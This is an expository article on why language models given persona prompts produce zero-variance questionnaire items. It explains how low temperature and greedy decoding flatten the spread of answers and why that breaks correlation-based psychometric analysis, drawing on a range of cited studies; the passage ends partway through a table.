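# Zero-variance questionnaire answers from language models: how near-deterministic decoding causes them and why they break psychometric analysis

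## Questionnaires, response tables and how a language model picks an answer

Researchers in psychology, political science and marketing give questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually repeat the questionnaire many times, each time with a persona prompt that tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a 46-year-old manager with a university degree. They then analyse the answers as if each persona were a human respondent. A zero-variance item, or constant item, is a question that gets the same answer from every persona. Most of the statistics that psychologists use to judge a questionnaire depend on differences between respondents, so a constant item either drops out of the analysis or makes it fail.

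Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found several such items in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They took the 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Singapore, wrote a persona prompt for each from 14 demographic variables, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 30 times as each persona. One question asked whether immigration offers people from poor countries a better living, with 0 for disagree, 1 for hard to say and 2 for agree. The real Singaporeans were split, with an average of 1.48 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.79. GPT-5.4 agreed all 60,360 times, whatever age, job, religion or ethnicity the prompt gave. The result was the same whether the model received the whole questionnaire at once or a few questions at a time.

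Seven of the study's 19 ethics questions also had a standard deviation of 0.00, including those on theft, bribery and terrorism, where the average answer was 1, "never justifiable". One of these seven zeros is probably due to rounding. Lam and colleagues dropped the items without variation before comparing the rest in pairs, which left 21 pairs of immigration items and 78 pairs of ethics items. Seven items make 21 pairs and 13 items make 78, so they must have dropped one immigration item and only six ethics items. If one answer out of 60,360 differs from the rest by one point, the standard deviation is 0.004, which rounds to 0.00.

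Zero-variance answers do not occur in every study. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed answers that GPT-4.1 gave at its least random setting, using long personas built from each participant's earlier survey records. None of the 133 items got the same answer for all 1,728 participants. In another of their datasets, from a model that its developers had trained further on human answers, 28 of 556 outcomes had zero variance.

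### Items and latent traits

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire, which the respondent answers on a numbered scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists usually write several items on one theme and average the answers to estimate a latent trait, such as extraversion or engagement at work, which nobody can observe directly. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) explains the causal theory behind this method. A person's level on the trait influences their answers to all the items that measure it, so those answers rise and fall together from one person to the next.

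Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the simplest version as

$$x = \lambda w + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the answer to an item, $w$ is the respondent's level on the trait, $\lambda$ is the item's loading (how strongly the trait shows in that item) and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that moves the answer. Factor analysis runs this backwards. It starts from the way answers move together across respondents and estimates the loadings.

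Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement should lower the score. For example, "I don't like changes" is reverse-keyed on a scale that measures a favourable attitude to change. On a five-point scale, the researcher recodes an answer $s$ to such an item as $6 - s$ before averaging. Reverse-keyed items also expose respondents who agree with everything. A bot that always picks 5 scores 5 on the ordinary items and, after recoding, 1 on the reverse-keyed ones, which no coherent opinion would produce.

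### The response table

Before any analysis the answers go into a response table, with one row per respondent and one column per item. Here is a small one, invented for illustration, in which five personas answer four items on a five-point scale:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Persona 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Persona 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Persona 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
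| Persona 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The variance of an item measures how far the answers in its column lie from their mean. With $n$ respondents, and $x_{ij}$ for the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$,

$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2$$

and the standard deviation $s_j$ is its square root. For item A the five deviations from the mean are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and dividing by $n - 1 = 4$ gives 0.5. For item D every deviation is zero, and so is the variance.

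Covariance does the same for two items at once. It multiplies each respondent's deviation on one item by the same respondent's deviation on the other:

$$s_{jk} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)(x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k)$$

Respondents who are above average on both items, or below average on both, increase the covariance. Items A and B have the products 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, so their covariance is 0.5. The covariance is 0.25 for A and C and 0.5 for B and C. A latent trait would show up in these covariances. In the one-trait model above, if the $\varepsilon$ terms are unrelated to the trait and to each other, the covariance of two items equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait. The covariance of D with each of the other items is 0, because each product contains a zero from column D.

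So far nothing has broken. Zero is a perfectly good variance and a perfectly good covariance. The trouble starts with correlation, which divides the covariance by the two standard deviations so that the result always lies between −1 and 1:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{s_{jk}}{s_j\,s_k}$$

A and B correlate at $0.5/\sqrt{0.5 \times 1.0}$, about 0.71. B and C also come to 0.71, and A and C to 0.5. For A and D the formula gives

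$$r_{AD} = \frac{0}{\sqrt{0.5}\times 0} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. It would be a mistake to write down 0 here. A correlation of zero is a finding, namely that two items vary and do so without any linear relation. Column D doesn't vary, so the data contain no information about what its answers would go along with if they did. Recoding is no help either: if D were reverse-keyed, its five 4s would become five 2s.

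Other measures of association fail in the same way. Lam and colleagues used Cramér's V, which suits answers that are categories and which takes the square root of

$$\frac{\chi^2}{n(\min(r,k)-1)}$$

where $r$ and $k$ are the numbers of different answers that occur on the two items and $\chi^2$ measures how far the cross-tabulated counts depart from what unrelated items would give. If one item has a single answer, then $\min(r,k)$ is 1 and the denominator is 0. The numerator is 0 too, since a table with only one row or column can't depart from the counts expected of it.

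Zero variance can occur in any format that yields a column of answers. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, studied "check all that apply" questions, where each option is effectively an item answered 0 or 1. He calls an option degenerate when every respondent gives the same value. In panels of up to 500 respondents, where the personas had to commit to a set of options, 100 of 206 option-model pairs were degenerate. No persona ticked the option in 85 of these pairs, and every persona ticked it in the other 15.

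Whether an item is constant also depends on what each row of the response table represents, which need not be a persona. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire of 300 new items that 25 models each answered 30 times, so each row is one run of one model. No item had zero variance within any model. Four items still barely distinguished the models, because the models' average answers all lay within half a scale point of one another. Which choice of rows makes sense depends partly on whether a model resembles one individual or a whole population, and researchers disagree about that.

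### From scores to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or, as in the answers to most questionnaires, a single digit. At each step the model assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A persona prompt affects the answer only because it is part of that text and so shifts the scores. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then picks one token. Suppose that after a persona prompt and item D, the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.12, 0.70 and 0.10. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, the recorded answer will be 4 in about seven out of ten runs.

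Temperature is the number the software divides the raw scores by before converting them to probabilities, and lower values shift more probability to the top answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, which is what sampling approaches as temperature falls to zero. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) treats greedy decoding and temperature zero as the same setting and uses it to remove all sampling randomness. In the example, greedy decoding would record a 4 on every run, and the response table would not show the 30% of probability on the other digits.

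Researchers often want this. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, uses greedy decoding throughout to minimise variation between runs. Other researchers no longer have the choice, because some recent models don't let the user set a temperature. Sampling can also produce a constant item. The GPT-5.4 answers from Singapore were sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

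### Three kinds of sameness

"The model always gives the same answer" can mean three different things, and they have different consequences for the response table.

It can mean that all personas give the same answer to an item, which makes that item's column constant, like D. Zero variance refers to this case.

It can also mean that one respondent gives the same number to every item. Such a respondent is a uniform responder, and their row is a constant row. Persona 4, with four 4s, is an example. A uniform responder doesn't make any item constant and may even add variance. Without persona 4, the variance of item A would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. In a table of only uniform responders, each giving a different number, no column would be constant and every pair of items would correlate at exactly 1. Recoding also distinguishes the two cases. If item B were reverse-keyed, persona 4's row would become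 4, 2, 4, 4 and no longer look uniform, whereas a constant column would stay constant.

Models from 2023 answered this way to some extent. Sühr and colleagues took each respondent's average score on ordinary items and subtracted the average recoded score on reverse-keyed items. The difference is close to zero for people on average and would be 4 for the bot that always picks 5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. More recent models do better on a related check. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found that ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively before recoding, as they should, in all 31 models tested for it.

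The last possibility is that one prompt, sent repeatedly, keeps getting the same reply. Within-persona variance, the variance of repeated answers under one fixed persona prompt, measures this. Between-persona variance is the variance of the average answer across personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which put 30 questions on morality to a model under 100 personas, computes between-persona variance this way for each question. Either variance can be near zero while the other is large. Greedy decoding is meant to remove within-persona variance, but the column still varies if different personas have different top answers.

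In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and asked two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, 15 questions about attitudes. The persona attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in the real people's answers. In the models' answers, the variance they accounted for equaled 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Repeating the same prompt added only 12% of the human variance that the attributes left unexplained. On these questions, the models answered almost identically when asked twice, and their answers differed more between personas than the attributes would warrant.

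Repeated runs can also add rows to a table without adding new respondents. Doudkin gave each persona only four attributes, so his 500 respondents came from between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and repeated draws from one prompt were close to deterministic. Peereboom and colleagues used no personas and instead varied the temperature at random. They allowed a temperature of zero only once, since a second run at zero would have copied the first.

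The item "I don't like changes" shows both patterns. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave it to 31 models under the personas of 30 Lithuanian employees, with 20 draws for each persona. On average across the models, repeated answers within a persona had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and the personas' mean answers had a standard deviation of 0.55. The employees' own answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. Gemini 3 Flash's persona means varied more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.95: one persona received nineteen 2s and one 1, and another received twelve 5s and eight 4s. GPT-5.4-mini's persona means had a standard deviation of only 0.07. It completed 560 draws, for 28 personas, and 552 of them were 2s and eight were other answers. A researcher who asked each of the 28 personas only once, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did in their main experiment, would have had a 60 to 66% chance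 of getting only 2s, depending on how the eight other answers were distributed among the personas.

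## How low temperature turns different personas into the same answer

GPT-5.4-mini's answers to "I don't like changes" varied so little that asking each persona once could easily have produced a constant item. A low temperature can produce one even from personas whose answer probabilities differ a lot. The reason lies in the softmax function, the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If answer $k$ has the raw score $z_k$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

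$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another cancels the sum and leaves

$$\frac{p_k(T)}{p_m(T)} = e^{(z_k - z_m)/T}$$

The relative probability of two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, divided by the temperature $T$. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling every gap. As $T$ approaches zero, the top answer's lead divided by $T$ grows without limit, so its probability approaches 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. The exception is an exact tie for first place, where the formula gives the tied answers equal probabilities, but greedy software picks one by some rule.

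Researchers who have a model's probabilities at temperature 1 can calculate those at other temperatures without the raw scores. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) does this by raising each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the digits 1 to 5 had probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.12, 0.70 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the probability of a 4 rises from 0.70 to about 0.95, while that of a 1 falls from 0.02 to less than 0.001.

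### One hundred personas with the same top answer

If an item has two answers, yes and no, and the raw score of yes is 2 points higher under every persona, the probability of yes at temperature 1 is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. On average, 12 out of 100 such personas would answer no, and the chance that all 100 answer yes is about 0.000003. At temperature 0.5, the probability of yes rises to 0.982 and the chance that all 100 answer yes rises to 0.16. At 0.25, with the same model, personas and question, these figures are about 0.9997 and 0.97, so the item nearly always gets the same answer from every persona.

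The same arithmetic can estimate how strong a preference must be to make an item constant without a low temperature. In the Singapore study, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer 60,360 times at temperature 1. With two possible answers, the gap would have to be about 11.4 for a 50% chance of this result.

So far the personas have been identical, which defeats the purpose of having them. A persona prompt normally shifts the gap, up for some personas and down for others. Here is the probability of yes for five personas with different gaps:

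| Gap between yes and no | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.25 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.9999999 | 1 |

Greedy decoding keeps only the sign of the gap between the yes and no logits. A persona with a gap of 4 is nearly certain to favor yes and one with a gap of 0.2 favors it only slightly, but both are recorded as yes. Personas with gaps of 0.2 and −0.2 are almost the same but get opposite answers. Even a large shift in the gap doesn't change the recorded answer unless it reverses the order of the two answers.

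Whether a whole column is constant therefore depends on how widely the personas' gaps vary relative to their average distance from zero. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. At temperature 1, the middle 95% of personas would say yes with probabilities from about 0.73 to 0.95. With greedy decoding, there is a 99.7% chance that 100 of these personas would all answer yes, which would hide this variation. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, about two personas in 100 prefer no, and the chance of a constant column drops to 10%.

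### Where the variance goes

The law of total variance makes this more precise. For an answer $X$ from a randomly chosen persona $P$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(X \mid P)]}_{\text{within personas}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid P])}_{\text{between personas}}$$

On a yes/no item scored 1 and 0, a persona that says yes with probability $p$ has an average answer of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, so

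$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

Greedy decoding replaces every $p$ above one half by 1 and every $p$ below it by 0. Since $p(1-p)$ is zero at both ends, the within-persona variance disappears. The between-persona variance can go either way, as three sets of personas show. Within each set the probabilities of yes range evenly between two limits:

| Range of yes probabilities | Average answer at temperature 1 | Variance within personas at temperature 1 | Variance between personas at temperature 1 | Average answer, greedy | Variance between personas, greedy |
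|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.164 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.185 | 0.037 | 0.75 | 0.188 |

When the personas' probabilities of answering yes lie between 0.6 and 0.95, every persona leans towards yes. As the temperature approaches 0, they all answer yes, and the item's total variance falls from about 0.17 to 0.

When the personas' probabilities of answering yes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the personas lean toward yes and half toward no. Greedy decoding turns each lean into a fixed answer, which triples the variance between personas from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a yes/no item is $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the overall share of yes answers. That share is one half with or without greedy decoding, so the total doesn't change, and greedy decoding only moves variance from within personas to between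 them. A researcher who collects one answer per persona can't detect this shift, because those answers reveal only the total variance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the ranges from 0 to 1 and from 1/3 to 1 as examples to warn against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. His probabilities belong to true/false test questions rather than personas, and his aim is a precise average score across many questions. With probabilities between 0 and 1, a single answer per question gives scores with a variance of 1/4. Averaging four answers per question halves that, and averaging very many brings it down towards 1/12, the variance of the probabilities themselves. With greedy decoding, the variance stays at 1/4 however many answers are averaged, because repeated answers are identical. With probabilities between 1/3 and 1, greedy decoding also changes the average score from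 2/3 to 3/4. Miller recommends averaging repeated answers or, where possible, using the model's probabilities directly. He makes an exception for researchers who want to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature.

*GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), combines these two examples into a single evaluation in which the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and the average moves from 2/3 to 3/4. In Miller's paper, the variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4 in the example where the average stays at one half. In the example where the average shifts, the variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

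Miller wants less variance, but someone analysing a questionnaire usually wants more, as long as it reflects differences between respondents. The increase from 1/12 to 1/4 doesn't help them, because it comes from rounding. Personas with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give opposite answers, those with 0.51 and 0.99 give the same answer, and repeating the question reproduces both errors exactly. Low temperature can therefore damage a response table by making items constant or by exaggerating differences on the items that still vary.

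Low temperature can also shift average answers a long way on scales with more than two points. If a persona gives a 3 with probability 0.34, and a 4 and a 5 with probability 0.33 each, its average answer is 3.99, but greedy decoding always records a 3. Abels and colleagues tested whether such shifts matter for predicting real survey results. They used several models' answer probabilities for World Values Survey questions to predict average answers in ten countries, then compared these with the real averages. Lowering the temperature made the predictions worse with every kind of prompt they tried, and predictions at 0.3, a temperature used in an earlier study, were worse than those at 1.

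### How much difference temperature makes in practice

Experiments mostly agree with the formula on the direction of the effect. Its size varies a great deal.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 193 World Values Survey questions to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model from 2024, under ten one-line personas such as "a person that identifies as male". They drew 500 answers per question and persona. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the variance of the answers, divided by the square of each question's range, by only 13%, from 0.078 to 0.068, but at the lower settings several questions received a single answer. At higher temperatures, Phi-3 more often produced text that matched none of the permitted answers. Williams and colleagues chose 0.9, at which each persona still gave the same answer every time to between 6 and 17 of the questions.

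*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.5 in three chatbots. For all three, item variances were lower at 0 than at 0.5, and lower than the human variances at both temperatures. The chatbots' variances rose when the prompt contained more information about the person. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) used specially trained models on two personality inventories and also found that answers were too concentrated at low temperatures. Raising the temperature widened the spread until it matched that of human respondents.

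Other researchers found almost no effect. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the averages and standard deviations of three survey indices barely changed across three temperature settings, and individual synthetic respondents' scores correlated strongly between settings. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, which asked models to choose travel destinations, counted an average of 17.8 different destinations when it varied the persona at temperature 0.2, and 17.6 with greedy decoding. This comparison is weak evidence about ordinary sampling, because a temperature of 0.2 already multiplies every gap between logits by five. When the same study raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, the spread of choices grew in all six configurations.

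The decomposition suggests why the results differ. If a model gives almost the same answer each time it gets the same persona, as most models did in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, there is little within-persona variance for a lower temperature to remove. If the persona prompts are detailed enough to change which answer is most likely, the column keeps its variance even at temperature zero.

Suchecki and Florès provide the clearest case of answers that still varied across personas under greedy decoding. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero, with personas that listed 31 attributes, including the person's own answers to 21 questions about values. Across the 15 attitude questions, Gemini's answers had on average 87% of the variance of the real people's answers, compared with 62% for GPT-5-mini, whose temperature users can't set. Rounding may have created part of Gemini's variance,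 because the persona attributes accounted for far more variance in its answers than in the human ones. But rounding can't fully explain this excess, because GPT-5-mini showed it too without the zero setting.

GPT-4.1 kept less of the human spread. In the data that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, the standard deviation of its answers at temperature zero was 63% of the human standard deviation on the median item, which corresponds to about 40% of the human variance. Checking only for constant columns would not have revealed a problem in either table.

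### Why researchers set the temperature to zero

Most researchers who chose temperature zero wanted to measure a model's character without sampling noise, and many of them weren't thinking about personas. In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced PsychoBench, a collection of 13 psychological questionnaires for language models. They set OpenAI's models to zero for "more deterministic results" and Llama 2 to 0.01, since its software didn't accept zero. Each model answered every questionnaire ten times, with the items reshuffled each time. GPT-4's neuroticism score, on a scale from 1 to 5, still had a standard deviation of 0.6 over the ten runs. Reshuffling changes the prompt, which can change the model's most likely answers. Temperature zero removes the randomness of sampling but leaves every effect of the prompt in place, including unwanted ones such as the effect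 of item order.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller reason for using a temperature of zero in *AIPsychoBench*. Psychologists who test people try to keep random variation in the answers low because they want to find stable characteristics. By analogy, Xie and colleagues set the temperature to zero for six models and averaged five runs over 777 questions. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise used 100 rounds of personality questionnaires at the lowest available temperature, and treated the variation between rounds as a measure of consistency.

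Lowering the temperature is only partly analogous to reducing noise in human testing. A psychologist averages over many items or occasions to approach the person's average answer, whereas greedy decoding returns the most probable answer. In the example with the digits 1 to 5, the average answer is 3.80, and the mean of enough repeated draws at temperature 1 would come close to that. The mean of five greedy runs is 4. This loss may be tolerable when describing one model, because the researcher still learns its most probable answer to each item and others can reproduce the result. But with a hundred personas, the later analysis depends on the differences between averages such as 3.80 and nearby values.

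Researchers who simulate whole populations have been less inclined to set the temperature to 0. According to the literature review in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), most survey simulations use 0.7 as a compromise between reproducibility and variety, while individual studies have used 0 for deterministic output, 0.2 for consistency and 1.0 for the most variance. The review also reports that on items with fixed answer options, temperature has little effect on any single answer but a larger effect on the distribution of many answers. A researcher who reads only a few test replies before choosing a setting is therefore unlikely to notice how it changes the distribution. It is safer to run several settings, as *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) did with 0, 0.1, 1 and each provider's default, although some providers didn't offer all of them.

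### Why answers at temperature zero can still differ

Hosted models, which run on a company's servers, often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make a model repeat itself exactly. Xie and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their results, and Didenko and colleagues quote a similar warning from the documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

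Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes its raw scores from a huge number of such sums.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that the order of additions varies mainly because the server processes different numbers of requests together. This number, called the batch size, depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different raw scores at noon and at midnight. Many engineers had attributed the variation to parallel processors finishing their work at unpredictable moments, but the same matrix multiplication,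 run 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The replies included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. The company then replaced the routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The batch-invariant kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

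Eighty versions of a 1,000-token reply don't mean that questionnaire answers would vary much. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A questionnaire answer is often a single token. Rounding can change it only if the two best answers have almost equal scores, and a persona with a gap of 2 is far from a tie. For longer replies to factual questions, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that 1 to 7% of greedy outputs differed in wording when repeated, but the answers had the same meaning more than 99% of the time.

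Small differences can grow more when a model reasons at length before answering or fills in a whole questionnaire in one reply, because a token changed early on becomes part of the text behind every later answer. Even then, the variation depends on server load and has nothing to do with the persona. If rounding changed a yes to a no in eight of 1,000 rows, the item's variance would be about 0.008 instead of zero. But the eight rows would belong to whichever personas happened to be near a tie when the server was busy, and the same prompts could produce a different eight the next day.

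## How concentrated model answers are before any temperature setting

If an item gets the same answer in every run even at temperature 1, the model's own probabilities must heavily favour one option. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) reported an early case in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, about 1,000 times each at temperature 1 on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model often called GPT-3.5.

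Park and colleagues could analyse only eight of the 14 studies. In the other six, all or nearly all runs gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on. One such question asked whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, and another asked whether the respondent would rather kiss a favourite film star or receive $50. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because answers to questions of taste and morality were as uniform as if each question had one correct answer. Their preregistered analysis plan hadn't allowed for this, since people generally thought that a temperature of 1 gave varied output.

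Two follow-up experiments tested how firmly the answers were fixed. In one, a "correct answer" stayed the same when the demographic details placed before the question changed. In the other, Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. Most of the uniform answers stayed the same, but the answer on political orientation flipped. In the original order, 99.6% of runs identified as conservative, and in the reversed order 99.3% identified as liberal, so the answer was almost constant each time but depended on the order of the options.

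GPT-5.4, a much newer model than text-davinci-003, also gave its 60,360 identical answers about immigration at temperature 1. Under the softmax formula, a moderate increase in temperature has little effect on answers this concentrated. If 99.6% of runs at temperature 1 answer yes to a yes/no item, the raw scores of the two answers differ by 5.5. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would lower the share of yes answers only to 97.5%, and raising it to 2 would lower it to 94%.

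### Six models and 190 runs per question

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, measured how concentrated the answers were in six newer models: OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B. They used a questionnaire that psychologists had given to 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Respondents read about four situations, such as doing poorly on an important test, and rate how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). The models answered as a white American, a Mexican and a Chilean, with Spanish prompts for the last two. Each model rated all 48 combinations of situation and emotion 190 times per persona at the default temperature, which gave 164,160 answers in all.

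To compare the spread of these answers with the human spread, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of scale points:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that fall on scale point $i$. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable an answer is. If all six points are equally common, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 6, and if every answer is the same, it is 1. The earlier example of an item with 70% of the probability on a 4 comes to 2.7 at temperature 1 and to 1.3 at temperature 0.5.

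The results, averaged over the emotions and over the six models, were:

| Persona | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.79 | 4.94 |
| Mexico | 3.30 | 5.26 |
| Chile | 3.23 | 5.26 |

The figures seem to pool the four situations for each emotion. If so, some of the models' spread comes from giving different ratings to, say, shame after a success and shame after a failure, and answers to any single prompt are more concentrated than 2.79 suggests. Phi and Qwen were exceptions under the Latin American personas, where they matched or exceeded the human spread on friendly feelings.

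The most uniform answers concerned positive emotions after a bad test. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, every model under the American persona gave the same rating to pride, self-esteem, friendly feelings and closeness to others, with zero variance across all runs. Yet they had chosen closeness to others after a bad test for a pilot because they expected its answers to vary most. The pilot answers led to the choice of 190 runs, so they must have varied somewhat, and "zero" may mean nearly zero for some models. The lack of variance also made Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, unusable.

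The American figure of 4.94 comes from 198 different people, while the figure of 2.79 comes from repeated runs of a single persona described only by nationality and ethnicity. A real person asked 190 times would presumably not use five of the six scale points evenly either. The comparison still shows that repeated sampling from one short description doesn't reproduce the variety of the group it describes.

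Mixing models would not necessarily help either, because they tend to favour the same answers. Ratings from two models correlated at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.47 between a model and the human participants.

### What a higher temperature changes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then looked for the highest temperature at which each model still gave usable answers. They settled on 1.5 for Gemini and DeepSeek and 1 for Phi, Mistral and Qwen, because at 1.5 more than 70% of the open models' replies broke the required format. OpenAI doesn't let users change o4-mini's temperature.

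For Gemini, Phi and Mistral, the effective number of scale points changed by less than 0.1 under every persona. For DeepSeek, it barely changed under the American persona but rose by 0.28 under the Mexican persona and 0.13 under the Chilean one. The Chilean rise is weak evidence of a temperature effect, because o4-mini's published figure also rose by a statistically significant 0.135 although its temperature hadn't changed. A rerun alone can apparently move the figure by that much.

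Qwen behaved differently. Under the American persona it had used between one and two effective scale points, fewer than any other model, and at temperature 1 this rose by 3.4, to roughly the human level. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unaltered, so Qwen's must have been widely spread all along, and a lower default setting had presumably hidden this. The wider spread didn't make the answers more human in other respects. Bhattacharyya and colleagues scored each model by adding a point for every difference between groups or emotions that matched the human data and subtracting one for every reversed difference, and on this score Qwen lost three points.

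The paper doesn't list the default temperatures, so for Phi and Mistral a setting of 1 may have been a small increase or none. A separate experiment on Mistral covered temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, and the American persona's ratings at these two extremes did not differ significantly on 24 of the 48 prompts. But the comparison used the Mann–Whitney U test, which mainly detects whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another. It can miss a large difference in spread when both sets have the same centre. The strongest evidence that temperature makes little difference therefore comes from Gemini, because its temperature was raised to 1.5 and its spread didn't change.

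*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* tested only low temperatures, 0 and 0.5. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 15 items about motives for exercise, on a scale from 1 to 6, in the role of 19 staff members of after-school programmes. Even at 0.5, the models' answers varied less than the staff's own. In trial runs, temperatures above 0.5 had produced chatty replies without clear item scores, so the experiment didn't test whether a much higher setting would close the gap.

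The same study found that, at both temperatures, the chatbots' average answers were more extreme than the staff's, with lower ratings on items that people rated low and higher ratings on items that people rated high. Extreme averages limit the variance. On a scale from $a$ to $b$, an item with mean $m$ can't have a variance above $(m-a)(b-m)$, apart from a small correction for sample size. On a scale from 1 to 6, this maximum is 5.25 for a mean of 4.5 but only 0.96 for a mean of 5.8.

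A word-association task can show whether models vary their answers more when they aren't limited to the few options of a rating scale. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models such a task, in which the respondent names the first words that come to mind after a cue such as "beach". They ran 490 cues 100 times each at four temperatures and counted the different first answers per cue. Human respondents, about 100 per cue, gave an average of 38.4 different first answers.

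| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
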